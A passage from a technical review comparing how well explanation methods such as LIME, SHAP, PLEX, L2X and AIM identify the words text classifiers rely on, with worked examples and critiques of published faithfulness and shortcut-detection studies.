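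Even a perfect copy would have the same limits as the scores it copies. In the earlier example, a switch word decides which pair of words the classifier uses. When words are restored in random order, the switch word comes back before any given word half the time, so Shapley values give both pairs half their effect. LIME's default settings at least favour the right pair. On the three models with control-flow features described earlier, Amoukou and Brunel found that Shapley values identified 41%, 30% and 44% of the relevant variables. LIME did at least as well on all three.

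### PLEX

Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva (2025), in *PLEX*, train a much smaller network, but it needs access to the classifier's internal embeddings. A BERT classifier produces one embedding for each word and one for the whole text, and bases its prediction on the latter. PLEX compares the two kinds using a Siamese network, which passes both inputs through the same layers and measures how similar the results are. The similarity, between −1 and 1, becomes the word's score. In training, PLEX tries to match scores from LIME or SHAP by minimising

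$$|s|\cdot|\hat{s}-s|$$

where s is the reference score and ŝ is PLEX's score. The factor |s| gives important words more influence, but it has a side effect. If s is zero, the expression is zero whatever score PLEX gives, so training doesn't discourage PLEX from crediting words that the classifier ignores.

The paper's abstract reports more than 92% agreement with LIME and SHAP, but the detailed results are less impressive. In a task with six emotions, PLEX and LIME chose the same top word in nearly 80% of sentences, but their top two words overlapped by only 55% and their top three by about 50%. The overlap was higher for longer lists, as expected, because lists that include every word must be identical. For a classifier that detects signs of depression, PLEX and SHAP gave the same sign to just over 75% of words. This rose to 98% for words with scores of at least 0.05 in either direction.

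*PFLex*, a shorter companion paper by Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva, tests a variant trained on LIME's scores. Deleting LIME's top word from each text lowered the emotion classifier's accuracy from 93% to 20%, while deleting the variant's top word lowered it to 34%, so the variant found a decisive word less often. The paper also reports a cosine similarity of over 90% between the two sets of scores for the top tenth of words, but this is a lenient measure. In a 30-word sentence, the top tenth is three words. If one method scores them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 and the other 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the cosine similarity is 0.92, although the rankings are opposite.

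PLEX took 0.55 seconds to explain a 30-word sentence, compared with 113 seconds for LIME or SHAP with 8,192 perturbations. The amount of computation fell by a factor of about 8,200, the number of perturbations PLEX avoids. Rahulamathavan and colleagues say that the computation LIME and SHAP need grows exponentially with the length of the sentence. Their measurements don't show this, because they increased the number of perturbations themselves, from 256 or 512 for ten-word sentences to 4,096 or 8,192 for 30-word sentences. By default, LIME uses 5,000 for a text of any length.

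Neither paper tests how the network handles texts unlike those it learned from. This is a serious gap, because a copy is most likely to differ from the original on such texts.

### Detecting bad predictions

*Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) gives an example of such an error. A classifier labels a lukewarm pizza review as negative. Shapley values calculated with a large amount of computation show that "not amazing" contributed to this label. A network trained to predict Shapley values misses that phrase and instead attributes the label to "Better than", from the review's opening remark that the pizza is better than most chain pizza.

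Their method tries to detect bad predictions and use more computation on them. One detector measures how much the scores differ across 20 trained copies of the network. It misses errors that all the copies share, which seem to be common in the networks trained by Yang and colleagues. The other learns to predict the size of the error from the text, using examples that have sampled Shapley values.

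When the predicted error is large, the method estimates the Shapley values from 12 random orderings and mixes them with the network's scores:

$$\lambda\,(\text{network's scores})+(1-\lambda)\,(\text{sampled scores})$$

Monteiro Paes and colleagues set λ, the weight on the network's scores, using other texts with similar predicted errors. If the network's scores have an average squared error of 0.3, the sampled scores have one of 0.1, and the errors are unrelated, the best λ is 0.25. The mixture's error is 0.0625 × 0.3 + 0.5625 × 0.1 = 0.075, lower than that of either set of scores alone.

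On Toxigen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements, the network's average squared error was 0.032. It was below 0.007 for the half of the texts whose explanations the detector rated most reliable, so it must have averaged at least 0.057 for the other half. The detector separated good from bad explanations less sharply on Yelp reviews, where the average error was 0.11 overall and just under 0.07 for the half rated most reliable.

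Mixing was especially useful on Toxigen, where the 12 orderings were less accurate than the network. Replacing the network's scores with them increased the error, while mixing the two reduced it. Mixing ranked the words about as well as replacement did, so the benefit was mainly in the size of the scores.

The extra computation is moderate. Twelve orderings of a 150-word review take about 1,800 classifier runs, so if one review in five needs them, the average is 360 extra runs per review. But the texts in these tests came from the same datasets as the training texts. A detector trained on ordinary restaurant reviews may not flag a legal complaint as unlike its training texts.

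### Real texts as neighbours

LIME's surrogate learns from fragments of one text, but a surrogate can also learn from real examples that resemble the input. *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* (Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar, 2018) introduces MAPLE, which finds these examples with a random forest. An example gets more weight if many of the forest's trees sort it into the same final group as the input, and MAPLE fits a linear model to the weighted examples. *LIMIS* (Yoon, Arik and Pfister, 2022) trains a network to choose the examples, rewarding choices that make the local model match the black-box model more closely.

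This approach avoids off-distribution fragments. It can also help with control-flow features, because the most relevant neighbours may all follow the same formula as the input. Its weakness is that words in real texts don't vary independently. We can see this in the four reviews used earlier, "Superb acting, dull plot" (0.7), "Superb acting, awful plot" (0.7), "Superb film" (0.9) and "Dull plot" (0.3). Both of these linear models reproduce all four outputs exactly:

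$$0.5+0.4\,[\text{superb}]-0.2\,[\text{dull}]-0.2\,[\text{awful}]$$

$$0.3+0.4\,[\text{acting}]+0.6\,[\text{film}]$$

The first model is the classifier's own rule, while the second uses only words that the classifier ignores. Deleting "acting" from the first review would show which model is right, since the output would stay at 0.7, but fitting a surrogate only to real reviews doesn't include this test. A larger corpus would rule out many false models, but the effects of words that nearly always occur together would remain hard to separate. So real neighbours supply more data but also change what the scores measure, much as L2X's averages do.

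Vo and colleagues noted in 2022 that the results for both methods were limited to tabular data. Text is harder because it has so many features. A table might have 20 columns, all filled in for every row, while two reviews may share few words besides "the" and "and". A version for text could use embeddings to find reviews with similar meanings, but it would still have to estimate each word's effect from reviews that mostly lack that word.

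### Adding up many explanations

Other methods start with explanations of many texts and combine them into an account of the whole model. The result depends heavily on how they combine the scores. Suppose that LIME has explained 10,000 reviews of films and cars, and that four of the words have these invented coefficients:

| Word | Reviews containing it | Coefficient in each | Total | Total of absolute values | Average absolute value |
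|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| masterpiece | 50 | +0.5 | 25 | 25 | 0.5 |
| enjoyed | 2,000 | +0.03 | 60 | 60 | 0.03 |
| unpredictable | 200 | +0.2 for films, −0.2 for cars (100 each) | 0 | 40 | 0.2 |
| the | 9,000 | random noise of about ±0.01 | about 0 | about 72 | 0.008 |

"Enjoyed" has a small effect in each review but the largest total. "Unpredictable" matters in every review that contains it, yet its total is zero because praise for plots cancels out complaints about steering. Adding absolute values prevents this but also stops the noise from cancelling, so "the" ranks first even though the classifier ignores it. The last column ranks "masterpiece" first but doesn't show that the word affects only one review in 200.

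Ribeiro and colleagues use absolute values, but their explanations list only a few words for each text. That limit would exclude most of the noise and probably most of the small coefficients of "enjoyed".

They use the totals to choose which explanations a person should read, in a procedure called submodular pick. It looks for a small set of texts whose explanations together cover the most important words, counting each word only once. Suppose that "superb" has an importance of 3, "dull" 2, "awful" 1.5 and "boring" 1. One text's explanation lists "superb" and "dull", a second lists "superb" and "awful", and a third lists "awful" and "boring". The procedure starts with the first text, whose words have a total importance of 5. The second text would then add only 1.5, because "superb" is already covered, while the third would add 2.5, so the procedure takes the third next.

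Choosing one text at a time in this way always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage. The person also reads complete explanations instead of averages, so if the procedure chooses both reviews, they can see that "unpredictable" helps in one and hurts in the other.

Ventura, Greco and colleagues (2022), in *Trusting deep learning natural-language models via local and global explanations*, developed a method for text called T-EBAnO. It groups the words of a text by their embeddings inside the classifier, deletes each group in turn, and compares the probability p of the predicted class before the deletion with the probability q afterwards. A group's influence is

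$$I=\frac{x}{1+|x|},\qquad x=(p-q)\left(\frac{p}{q}+\frac{q}{p}\right)$$

Deleting "superb" from our usual film review lowers the probability from 0.7 to 0.3, which gives an influence of 0.52. Deleting groups of words can reveal redundant evidence if words with similar meanings are in the same group.

To describe the whole model, T-EBAnO takes only the most influential group from each text. For a class c and a word w, it calculates

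$$A(c,w)=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{\text{texts predicted as }c} n_w\max(0,I)$$

where N_c is the number of texts that the classifier assigns to c, and n_w is how often w occurs in a text's most influential group. Every word in the group receives the influence of the whole group. In one of Ventura and colleagues' examples, the group consists of "was", "awful", "bad" and "movie", so "movie" gets as much credit as "awful".

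A second index corrects for this by subtracting the word's average A in the other classes and replacing negative results with zero. If "movie" has an A of 0.30 for positive reviews and 0.28 for negative ones, its second index for positive reviews is only 0.02. But the subtraction also removes words that matter to both classes for good reasons, such as "not", which can reverse both praise and criticism. If the A of "not" is 0.25 for both classes, its second index is zero for both, although the classifier relies on the word in both.

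Neither index counts evidence against a prediction. If "dull" lowers the probability that a review is positive but the classifier still labels the review positive, the word adds nothing to either index.

A simpler approach skips the individual explanations. Shakeel (2020), in *Local vs. Global Interpretations for NLP*, describes work in progress on running a film-review classifier on single words, placed at each possible position in the text. This can score any word in the vocabulary, including "awful" when the review being explained doesn't contain it. But a single word is an extreme kind of fragment, and the test can't detect interactions, such as the one between "long" and "awful" in our invented classifier.

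### Averaging within groups

Opposite effects are less likely to cancel out if a method averages only over inputs that the model treats alike. The earlier study of machine-written dialogue did this by pooling scores separately for each type of dialogue act. R-LOCO, Amoukou and Brunel's method, doesn't need such categories to be defined in advance.

R-LOCO groups data points by how much the prediction suffers without each variable. In the model where X₆ decides between adding X₁ and X₂ and adding X₃ and X₄, the average results for the two cases are, by Amoukou and Brunel's calculation,

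$$\left(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,0,0,0,\tfrac13\right)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\left(0,0,\tfrac13,\tfrac13,0,\tfrac13\right)$$

These differ in the four variables that the model adds up, so grouping the points by their results tends to separate the two formulas. Grouping them by the values of the variables identified 89% of the relevant variables on this model, compared with R-LOCO's 97%. Averaging over all data points gave 50%, no better than chance.

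Averaging within a group also changes the meaning of the scores. Suppose X₁ is 0.01 at a point where the model adds X₁ and X₂. X₁ contributes almost nothing to this prediction, but R-LOCO gives it the group's average of 1/3. The test counts this as correct because it treats every variable in the active formula as relevant. The group average is the better answer for someone who wants to know which formula the model used, but not for someone who wants to know what determined this particular prediction.

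Amoukou and Brunel also tested R-LOCO on two real tabular datasets, one about diabetes and one about California, in which the variables depend on one another. They did not test it on text. For each dataset, they masked the variables that each method ranked highest and measured how much the predictions worsened. R-LOCO beat every other method on the diabetes data. On the California data, it was best at finding the top three variables, but a rival method that also divides the data into regions was slightly better at finding the rest.

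### What averaging can't restore

Averaging over many texts reduces random errors, but not errors that every explanation shares. If sampling noise gives a word's coefficient a standard error of 0.01 in each text, the standard error of the average over 100 texts is 0.001. But if a classifier's odd behaviour on fragments hides a word's effect in every text, the average will miss it too. Similarly, adding up surrogates that have no term for the interaction between "not" and "bad" will not produce one.

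Averages over other texts can sometimes reveal a word that LIME underrates in one text, such as one of ten redundant words of praise. But they don't show how much the word matters in that text. An average of 0.1 could mean a coefficient of 0.1 in every review, or a coefficient of 1 in a tenth of them and zero in the rest. Measuring the word's effect in a particular review requires running the classifier on altered versions of that review.

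## Which methods find more of what the model uses?

Bang and colleagues compared LIME, L2X and VIBI on film reviews, but they computed their main scores with approximators rather than the classifier itself. Vo and colleagues ran the classifier on the words each method selected, so theirs is probably the most direct comparison of LIME with learned explainers on text. They also tested their own method, AIM, which combines the two approaches.

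### How AIM works

AIM trains three networks together on many texts. A selector gives each word in a text a probability of being kept. To create each perturbation, AIM uses these probabilities to sample which words to keep and blanks out the rest. An explainer takes the same text and returns a matrix W of weights, with one row for each word and one column for each class. As in L2X, an approximator predicts the classifier's label from the kept words.

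For each perturbation, AIM adds up the kept words' weights for each class and converts the totals into probabilities with the softmax function. The loss is small if the label that the classifier gives to the perturbation, ỹ, gets a high probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_1=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\,\mathrm{softmax}\left(W_x^{\top}z\right)_{\tilde y}\right]$$

As in LIME, z shows which words remain. This step corresponds to LIME's regression, except that one network produces the weights for every text.

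Take the review "Long film, dull plot, superb acting". Suppose AIM gives "superb" a weight of 2 for the positive class, "dull" a weight of 1 for the negative class, and zero everywhere else. The full review has totals of 2 and 1, which softmax turns into a probability of 0.73 for positive. Without "superb", the totals are 0 and 1, and softmax gives negative a probability of 0.73. Our invented classifier gives the two texts probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 for positive, so it also labels the first positive and the second negative.

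The other main loss trains the selector and the approximator G. It compares G's predictions with y, the classifier's label for the full text:

$$\mathcal{L}_2=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log G(z\odot x)_{y}\right]$$

This encourages the selector to keep words that reveal the original label, so the perturbations concentrate on those words. AIM minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_1+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_2+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert W_x\rVert_{2,1}\right]$$

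where the last term pushes the weights of unhelpful words towards zero. To explain a new text, AIM runs the explainer network once and lists the words with the highest weights for the predicted class. Unlike L2X, it doesn't need to know the number of words before training.

AIM can also miss a word, because it learns from the classifier's labels rather than its probabilities. Deleting "dull" from the full review raises the positive-class probability from 0.7 to 0.9, but the label stays positive, so AIM learns nothing from this deletion. It can learn about "dull" only from perturbations that also lack "superb".

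The explainer network also replaces negative weights with zero, so "dull" can count against the positive class only through its weight for the negative class. It won't stand out in a list of reasons for a positive label, and a user would have to look at the negative column as well to see its effect.

### AIM, L2X, LIME and VIBI on the same classifiers

Vo and colleagues used three datasets, each with a different kind of classifier. A GRU, a recurrent network similar to an LSTM, classified IMDB film reviews with 85.4% accuracy. An LSTM combined with a Transformer layer detected hateful or offensive posts in HateXplain with 69.6% accuracy. A convolutional network sorted AG News articles into four topics with 89.7% accuracy.

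Each explainer selected ten words per text, and Vo and colleagues report averages over five initialisations. Their main measure, which they call faithfulness, is the post-hoc accuracy that Chen and colleagues used for L2X:

| Texts | AIM | L2X | LIME | VIBI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 99.6% | 84.8% | 79.0% | 56.8% |
| Hateful posts | 93.0% | 75.3% | 80.6% | 67.3% |
| News articles | 97.9% | 90.1% | 86.6% | 66.6% |

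AIM did best on every dataset. But VIBI did worse than LIME on all three, by 13 to 22 points, and L2X did worse than LIME on the posts, so training on many texts is not enough to beat LIME on this measure. In a smaller test by Vo and colleagues on two tabular datasets, another learned explainer, INVASE, also did worse than LIME, scoring 91.0% and 81.9% compared with LIME's 93.0% and 86.6%.

VIBI's score of 56.8% on film reviews is strange, because with two classes it is not much better than guessing. All 18 combinations of settings that Vo and colleagues tried scored between 55% and 57%. VIBI's approximator may have learned to interpret words that mean little to the classifier. But VIBI differs from L2X only in its penalty, and the two scored almost the same in Bang and colleagues' tests. Vo and colleagues tried no β below 0.1. A run with β = 0, which removes the penalty, should score about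 the same as L2X, and would show whether the penalty or something in the implementation caused the gap.

The study also measured the effect of removing the ten words, the similarity of explanations for similar texts, and computing time:

| Measure | Texts | AIM | L2X | LIME | VIBI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in log-odds after removal | Film reviews | 7.53 | 2.92 | 2.25 | 0.09 |
| | Hateful posts | 4.98 | 2.81 | 3.18 | 1.41 |
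| | News articles | 7.14 | 4.36 | 1.38 | 0.03 |
| Overlap for similar texts | Film reviews | 6.1% | 4.5% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| | Hateful posts | 6.7% | 3.4% | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| | News articles | 6.5% | 6.0% | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| Time in minutes | Film reviews | 11 | 7 | 551 | 8 |
| | Hateful posts | 3 | 2 | 222 | 2 |
| | News articles | 11 | 22 | 137 | 15 |

The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). A fall of 7.53 takes a probability from 0.999 to about 0.35, while a fall of 2.25 takes it only to about 0.99. This is better evidence for AIM than the faithfulness scores are, because it shows that the selected words affected the prediction while the rest of the review was still there.

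To measure overlap, Vo and colleagues compared each text with 20 similar texts that had the same predicted label. They left out stopwords (common function words) and divided the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both lists. An overlap of 6% means two lists of ten words have about one word in common. AIM's explanations are more consistent than LIME's, but the difference is less than one word per list. A higher overlap isn't always better, since an explainer that often picks the same general words of praise would score well.

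LIME has no training phase, so its time is presumably the time it took to explain the test texts.

Finally, 30 university students guessed the sentiment of 50 film reviews from ten words per review. The classifier had labelled all of these reviews correctly. When the students didn't answer "neutral", they were right 90.1% of the time with AIM's words, 84.1% with LIME's and 83.0% with L2X's. But they answered "neutral" for 19% of LIME's lists, compared with 12% of L2X's and 8% of AIM's. If we count these answers as failures, L2X does better than LIME, with scores of about 83% for AIM, 73% for L2X and 68% for LIME. The test didn't include VIBI, and it measures how useful the words are to a reader, which may differ from how useful they were to the classifier.

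### What did AIM gain from other texts?

Vo and colleagues also tested incomplete versions of AIM on the film reviews:

| Version | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Complete AIM | 99.6% |
| Only the selector and approximator | 80.7% |
| Complete training, but words ranked by the selector | 80.2% |
| Only the explainer network, with LIME-style perturbations | 61.7% |

The last row is the most informative about global information because it shows that sharing one network across all reviews did not help by itself. The version in that row learned from the whole training set but scored 61.7%, below the 79.0% that LIME reached by fitting each review separately.

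AIM's advantage seems to come mainly from the selector, which uses other texts to learn which perturbations are worth trying. The experiment doesn't quite isolate the selector's effect, because removing the selector also removed the approximator and its loss. Running LIME with perturbations from AIM's trained selector would help. If LIME's scores then came close to AIM's, we would know that the choice of perturbations matters more than the shared explainer network.

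### How was LIME run?

Vo and colleagues ran LIME with 5,000 perturbations per text, its usual number. They tried five bandwidths, from 0.15 to 0.35, and reported the one with the highest faithfulness. They found that LIME's faithfulness improved with more perturbations, but 5,000 was the most their resources allowed.

On film reviews, LIME scored 67%, 79%, 74%, 69% and 70% at the five bandwidths. These are all whole percentages, unlike the other methods' scores. This would be very unlikely if LIME had been tested on all 5,000 test reviews, so Vo and colleagues may have tested it on only 100, or rounded its scores. With 100 reviews, a score of 79% has a standard error of about 4 points, so chance could explain the 5.8-point gap between LIME and L2X, but not the gap between LIME and AIM.

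A more serious uncertainty is how Vo and colleagues chose LIME's top ten words. They may have taken the ten highest coefficients, which would all belong to words that support the class if there are at least ten such words, or the ten largest in absolute value, which could include words that count against it.

This choice can decide whether LIME passes the test. Suppose a classifier starts at 0.5, and a review contains twenty words that each add 0.05 and two that each subtract 0.3, so the output is 0.9. The ten words with the largest effects are the two negative words and eight of the positive ones. Given only these ten, the classifier returns 0.3 and the label changes, even though the list correctly includes the two most influential words. Given ten positive words instead, it would return 1.0 and the label would stay the same, so LIME would pass.

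Vo and colleagues don't state which ranking they used, but their results suggest that they ignored the signs. In another test, they asked each method for words supporting a particular class and checked whether the classifier predicted that class from those words. For the two classes, LIME succeeded on 50.0% and 50.5% of the film reviews, and on 24.3% and 74.2% of the posts. Each pair adds up to about 100%, as we would expect if the word lists didn't depend on the requested class. With signed rankings, both figures should be well above chance. AIM scored 98% and 99% on the film reviews.

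One of the printed examples shows the same thing. For a film review, LIME's list of words supporting the positive class includes "boring" and "unfortunately". A ranking that took the signs into account would be unlikely to include them there.

If LIME's lists did include words that counted against the prediction, its scores on both main tests are too low. Keeping such words makes the classifier more likely to change its label, and removing them raises its confidence instead of lowering it. Rerunning the tests with signed rankings would take little computation, because it needs no new LIME explanations. LIME might then overtake L2X on more of the datasets, but it is hard to guess how much of AIM's lead would remain.

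### What do faithfulness tests measure?

Even with signed rankings, these tests wouldn't directly count the words an explanation leaves out. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) defines the two standard scores as differences in the probability of the predicted class:

$$\text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(\text{selected words only})$$

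$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(\text{text without the selected words})$$

A good explanation should have a low sufficiency score, since the selected words alone should preserve the prediction, and a high comprehensiveness score, since removing them should weaken it. For "Long film, dull plot, superb acting", with an output of 0.7, two possible explanations score as follows:

| Explanation | Output for these words only | Sufficiency | Output without them | Comprehensiveness |
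|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| superb, dull | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Both scores are better for the explanation that omits "dull", even though deleting that word changes the output by 0.2. Lists of words that support the prediction do better on these tests, and AIM is designed to produce such lists. On all three datasets, the classifier's average confidence in its original label was higher with only AIM's ten words than with the whole text. We would expect this if AIM's lists leave out evidence against the prediction.

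A high score for the selected words alone is also weak evidence that the classifier used them in the full text, as Hsia and colleagues' experiment showed. For AIM, the fall in log-odds when the selected words are removed partly answers this objection, because removing words the classifier had ignored would not have lowered its confidence so much.

Another problem is that the altered texts are unlike real ones. In the film-review test, the classifier received ten words and up to 390 blanks. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) warns that removing or keeping whole words in this way can create inputs unlike those the classifier was trained on. AIM has an advantage here because, unlike L2X, it trains on the classifier's labels for texts with blanked-out words, so it can learn how this classifier reacts to blanks. The 2023 paper also points out that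 researchers have no ground truth for checking the measures. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) makes the related criticism that some measures are too similar to the way an explainer works.

The choice of filler can also change the results. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) points out that different treatments of missing features lead to different explanations and evaluation scores. In one of Vo and colleagues' tabular tests, on predicting people's incomes, AIM scored 99.0% and LIME 86.6% when average values replaced the unselected features. When random noise replaced them instead, the same explanations scored 86.3% for AIM and 83.3% for LIME, so AIM's lead shrank from 12 points to 3.

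### Tests with planted shortcuts

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by training a classifier to rely on words they have planted, so that they know which words a correct explanation should contain. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues did this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), using short film-review sentences, full film reviews and Wikipedia comments that might be toxic.

They added examples containing invented tokens whose presence determined the label. There were three kinds of shortcut:

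- With a single token, its presence alone determined the label.
- With a token in context, an indicator token determined the label only if another special token was also present.
- With an ordered pair, the label depended on which of two tokens came first.

The classifiers trained on these data correctly labelled at least 99.7% of new examples with shortcuts. Classifiers trained on the original data got 50% right, no better than chance. So the first group had learned the shortcuts, and the other words could not explain their accuracy.

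Bastings and colleagues then checked how many of the shortcut tokens each method ranked at the top. They looked at only as many top-ranked tokens as the shortcut contained (one or two), so every omitted token lowered the score. This test therefore measures omissions much more directly than the tests by Vo and colleagues.

The table gives the range of scores across the three datasets. LIME used 3,000 perturbations, made by replacing words with the token for unknown words. The gradient method scores a word by the size of the classifier's gradient for it, so it needs access to the classifier's internals.

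| Shortcut | LIME, BERT | Gradients, BERT | LIME, LSTM | Gradients, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single token | 98–100% | 99% | 100% | 37–100% |
| Token in context | 59–88% | 87–99% | 66–85% | 50–54% |
| Ordered pair | 71–78% | 96–100% | 66–85% | 51–56% |

LIME almost always found shortcuts that were a single token, but when a shortcut had two tokens, it often missed one. A score of 59% means that its top two words contained on average 1.2 of the two shortcut tokens. The gradient method did much better on BERT, so LIME missed words that another method could find using only the text being explained. But on the LSTM, LIME did better than the gradient method on all the two-token shortcuts. The gradient method also requires access to the inside of the classifier, which some users don't have.

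For ordered pairs in full film reviews, LIME's score on BERT rose from 44% with 100 perturbations to 70% with 1,000, but only to 71% with 3,000, so sampling noise can't explain most of the remaining errors. As we saw earlier, LIME should give both tokens high coefficients if the model follows a simple rule that needs both. BERT therefore probably reacts in a more complicated way when one is missing.

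LIME's results also depended on how it removed words. Replacing them with the unknown-word token usually worked better than using BERT's special mask token, and deleting them worked worse on average than either replacement. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT had seen the unknown-word token during its training on the task, but not the mask token. Off-distribution perturbations therefore probably caused some of LIME's omissions, and a better replacement token could fix these without using any other texts. LIME deletes words from text by default, so users of the standard software may get somewhat worse results than those in the table.

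The study shows that LIME can miss words, but not that learned explainers would find them, because it did not include L2X, VIBI or any other learned explainer. Each score also comes from a single trained classifier. Learned explainers may have particular trouble with the token-in-context test, where one token is a control-flow feature, meaning that it decides whether the other counts. L2X tended to leave out such features in the experiments by Jethani and colleagues.

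Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted more natural shortcuts. They trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to classify excerpts from film reviews. In about 0.3% of the training examples, they replaced an actor's name so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. Inserting the second actor's name into positive reviews then lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%.

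Eshuijs and colleagues then compared scores for the "bad" actor's name with scores for random names in 1,000 positive reviews. By ROC-AUC, LIME separated the two kinds of name about as well as their own method, HTA, and better than integrated gradients.

HTA did better on Cohen's d, the difference between the average scores of shortcut names and random names, divided by the typical spread of the scores. If the averages are 0.3 and 0.1 and the spread is 0.1, Cohen's d is 2. A larger value makes it easier to choose a score above which a name counts as suspicious. HTA also needs only one run of the model, compared with 3,000 for LIME, but it requires access to the model's attention mechanism.

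This result is encouraging for LIME because the shortcut was an ordinary name with a strong but incomplete effect. But Eshuijs and colleagues measured how well the scores separated known names, not how often the planted name reached the top of LIME's list, so the result doesn't show that an analyst would have noticed the name without knowing what to look for.

### Results on newer classifiers

Later studies have mostly compared LIME with methods that use a classifier's internals or with other per-instance explainers. *Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI* (2024) compared it with two methods that use internals, integrated gradients and GlobEnc, on transformer classifiers of hate speech and of replies to it. Removing the words that LIME ranked highest changed the classifiers' probabilities more than removing those chosen by either of the other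 methods. In a user study, LIME also did better than both on most measures, including how understandable and helpful the explanations were.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tests explanation methods on a 0.8-billion-parameter language model, using 100 examples. LIME and two versions of SHAP did better than deleting one word at a time, both when the test removed the top words and when it kept only those words. When the model decided whether medical cases were emergencies, LIME had the highest comprehensiveness, 0.455, but one SHAP version was better at preserving the prediction with only the selected words. These tests alter several words at once, which suits methods that learn from such alterations.

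None of these studies includes L2X or VIBI, and neither does the comparison that introduced LIME-LLM. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) tests its method on several language models, including Llama-2 from 2023, but compares it with methods based on attention or internal activations. There seems to be no published test of LIME against L2X or VIBI on a current language model.

Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026), in *What You Read is What You Classify*, come closest with a learned explainer for a transformer, though they tested it on DNA sequences rather than text. Their explainer gives each segment of a sequence a value between 0 and 1 and multiplies the segment's embedding by it. During training, the classifier itself must identify the organism from these scaled embeddings, so there is no separate approximator that could learn a private code. Other terms in the loss favour small, continuous regions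 and require the classifier to be uncertain when given only the rest of the sequence.

The explainer took under 16 hours to train and 20 minutes to process 103,638 sequences. LIME needed 26 seconds per sequence at each of three levels of classification, or about a month per level for the whole set. Berman and colleagues show LIME's output for only one sequence, however, and judge it by how readable it is. They don't measure whether LIME or their explainer finds more of what the classifier uses.

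Their results also show how much a learned explainer can depend on partial weights. With the original values, the classifier's accuracy at the broadest level of classification was 98.4%, close to the 99.1% it achieved on complete sequences. When the researchers rounded each value to 0 or 1, accuracy fell to 76.4%, even though about two thirds of the sequence was still visible. Berman and colleagues don't report the accuracy for a random two thirds of each sequence, so it is hard to tell how much better the explainer's choice was.
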